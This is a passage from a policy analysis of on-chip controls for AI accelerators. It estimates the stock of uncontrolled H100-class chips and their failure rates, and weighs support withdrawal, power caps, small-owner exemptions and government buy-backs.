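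There are enough old chips for many such clusters. Epoch AI's sales estimates total about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, enough for 220 groups of 16,384. Most belong to companies with no reason to misuse them, and a secret cluster of that size would be difficult to assemble. It would draw about 27 MW, at the 1.66 kW of site power per H100 used earlier, and satellites can reliably spot sites of 10 MW. But a 10 MW site could hold about 6,000 H100s, which would match GPT-4's training compute in 117 days. Public methods also miss many larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power in September 2026, across 86 sites.

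### How long controls would take to arrive

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of serious technical work to make on-chip controls secure enough. Ansari cites a further four years for the controls to spread widely enough to be useful. If the work began in January 2027, the controls would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

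The estimate is almost three years old, and progress since then has been slow. In April 2026, Ansari judged that counters measuring a chip's computation and off-switches built into the hardware still needed research and development. Software location checks were closer to ready, and physical inspections were already possible.

Four years for controls to spread is plausible if growth continues at 2.6-fold a year. Chips without controls would then make up about 2 percent of the total four years after the first controlled ones shipped (0.97^4 ÷ 2.6^4). If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would still make up 17 percent.

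The amount of uncontrolled computing power depends mostly on when the controls start. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that the longer controls take, the larger the pool of chips without them grows. If the 15 million H100-equivalents counted in January 2026 grew 2.6-fold each year, the total would reach 39 million by the end of 2026, about 160 million by mid-2028 and 1.8 billion by the end of 2030. The last two dates are the ends of the CNAS development range. Growth will probably slow before the end of 2030, because even at the B200's efficiency, 1.8 billion H100-equivalents would draw about 780 GW for the chips alone, more than a fifth of the world's average electricity generation. More efficient chips could delay that slowdown.

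At this growth rate, each year of delay multiplies the stock of uncontrolled chips by 2.6. If 3 percent of those chips failed each year, the stock would take 31 years to shrink back to its earlier size. At 9 percent, it would take ten years. Starting controls a year earlier therefore matters far more than whether old chips fail at 1 percent a year or 9 percent.

Adding controls to chips already in use would reduce the problem, and O'Gara and colleagues call methods that allow this "especially valuable". CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates and an early form of operating licence for exported chips. Software location checks could work on the H100 and later NVIDIA chips, but apparently not on the A100 or its export version for China, the A800. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about a million A100s and A800s in 2022 and 2023, equal to 320,000 H100s, or about 2 percent of the total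 in January 2026. This leaves out earlier sales and other makers' chips, but it suggests that the generations hardest to retrofit already account for little of the world's computing power. Even so, those chips could do as much arithmetic as about 20 clusters of 16,384 H100s.

The calculation also assumes that every maker builds the controls into its chips. Ansari argues that governments can require this only while a few companies make almost all advanced chips. That period may last about as long as it takes to develop and spread the controls. If China learned to make large numbers of competitive chips by then, new chips without controls could become a bigger problem than old ones.

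### What could shorten or lengthen their use

A government or vendor could also act on the old chips indirectly. For each of four policies, the table shows which limit would end the chips' use first and which lawful users would have the most trouble.

| Policy | Limit that binds first | Lawful users hit hardest |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA withdraws support | Supported life for clouds, physical life for most other owners | Small labs without software engineers |
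| Nobody can buy spare parts | Physical life | Owners of only a few servers |
| Power cap, with new chips on sale | Economic life | Owners who can't afford new chips |
| No new chips | Physical life | Users who rent their computing power |

If NVIDIA ended all updates for the A100 and H100 at the end of 2027, cloud providers would have to stop renting them out first. A company that ran its own models could keep using them with unchanged software until the hardware failed.

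Withdrawing software support for old chips would barely hinder someone who wanted to train a forbidden model, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the software available then. The burden would fall on small lawful users, who have few GPUs over which to spread the cost of maintaining old software.

It would also give up a way of adding controls. Owners who want security fixes might accept an update that includes a location check, but they have no reason to install one that offers them nothing. A government that wanted to reach old chips through software would do better to ask NVIDIA to support them for longer.

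If replacement modules could no longer be sold, fleets would shrink at the rates in the survival table. Failures would have to remove 13 percent of the remaining chips each year to halve the number working within five years, which is more than the rough upper limit from Meta's run. Owners in China have kept their chips running without official spares by paying independent workshops to repair them.

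Large owners can combine working parts from several servers, which small owners can't do. If 3 percent of GPUs failed each year, an owner of 1,000 eight-GPU servers could still assemble about 833 complete ones after six years. A university department with a single server would have a 23 percent chance that all eight GPUs still worked (0.97^48). On average, 6.7 would still work, enough for small jobs but not for work that needs all eight. Universities could reduce the problem by sharing spare modules.

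A cap on a site's electricity could lead its operator to remove old chips much faster than they fail. At late-2026 rental prices, an operator that can buy and cool B300s earns more by using the limited power for those instead. The replacements could also carry controls.

The old chips might stay in service, because the operator could sell them to someone with spare power. If the cap applied only to large sites, the chips would tend to move to smaller ones, which would be harder for inspectors to find. A cap would therefore work best with a registry that recorded each resale.

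A university lab might not be able to afford new GPUs. Under a campus power cap, it would have to run fewer GPUs or slow them all down. Its research doesn't earn rental income, so the price a commercial customer would pay for the power is a poor measure of what the old chips are worth to the lab.

If a government stopped or sharply limited the supply of new accelerators, the old ones would become more valuable. A power cap would no longer lead operators to retire them, because there would be nothing better to install.

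Rents for old chips rose in 2026 without any such restriction, even as the world's computing capacity grew quickly. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power soon if current trends continue. With no new supply, owners could afford repairs that don't pay today, and they would have more reason to keep their chips cool, which would lower the failure rate. Of the 39 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2026, about 32 million would still work after six years at a 3 percent annual failure rate, and they would be the world's entire supply.

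Even if new chips stayed on sale, customers' dislike of the controls could have some of the same effect. On five-year contracts, the B300 only narrowly beats old chips at a site with a power cap, so even a modest preference for chips without controls could delay the replacement of old ones. But if banks or governments would rent only chips that could prove their location, owners would replace the old ones sooner.

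Stopping supply would favour those who already own chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Universities and small companies that rent chips would have to compete with them for a fixed supply. Countries with few chips would have little chance of getting more.

### Exempting small owners

Scher and colleagues would let people keep groups of chips outside monitored sites if their combined computing power is no more than that of 16 H100s. They estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so many university labs would fall within the limit. At 35 percent utilisation, a group at the limit could do 1.7 × 10^23 operations in a year, and would need 120 years to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

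The exemption would also spare inspectors from visiting thousands of sites that pose little risk. But it leaves gaps, because one exempt group could reach 10^22 operations in 21 days, and the draft would require approval and monitoring for training runs above that level. An exempt lab would have to apply for approval even though nobody was monitoring its chips.

People could also link exempt groups over the internet, but matching the 16,384 H100s would take 1,024 groups, even ignoring the losses from slow connections. Ansari cites Krys and colleagues' finding that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than the largest ones, and coordinating a thousand owners in secret would be hard. For now, the risk from exempt groups seems small compared with the cost of inspecting them all.

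The compute limit might have to fall as training becomes more efficient, and harmless users would then be affected first. Ansari cites Puri's warning that simply lowering limits to catch small but dangerous systems would disrupt many academic and business uses. A better rule might also depend on who owns the chips or how they are connected.

Some universities would already be over the limit. Delta's 448 A100s and 608 H100s have the 16-bit performance of about 750 H100s, 47 times the exempt amount. A supercomputer centre like Delta would be fairly easy to monitor because it has a single owner, a public address and job records. Inspectors could check those records without stopping the research.

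### Buying old chips back

A government could instead pay owners to give up chips that can't carry controls. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans, and none of the policy categories they list is a buy-back, but their argument about hidden chips offers some support for one. If every new chip enters a monitored site, inspectors need to find the existing stock only once, when the agreement begins. Paying for old chips at that point would give lawful owners a reason to declare them.

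At the eBay seller's price of about $6,200 per GPU, the million A100s and A800s sold in 2022 and 2023 would cost about $6.3 billion to buy. Many owners would refuse that price, because an A100 with a steady customer earns more than $6,200 a year after running costs. The offer would mainly attract owners whose chips were idle for lack of space or power. Buying those chips would still be useful, since idle chips are the most likely to go to an unknown buyer.

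Buying H100s would cost far more. On a five-year contract at $1.76 an hour, an H100 earns about $12,100 a year after running costs. Five years of that income, discounted at 10 percent a year, is worth about $46,000. Buying all 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024 at that price would cost about $165 billion, roughly a sixth of the world's yearly AI capital spending, which Epoch AI says is approaching $1 trillion. That would be a poor use of money if software updates can add location checks to the same chips.

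A buy-back should also come before any restriction on new chips, because the restriction would raise the price of old ones. Instead of destroying the chips it bought, the government could run them in a monitored hall and let universities use them remotely, which would replace some of the computing power that researchers lost. But owners who wanted old chips for their lack of controls would be the least likely to sell.
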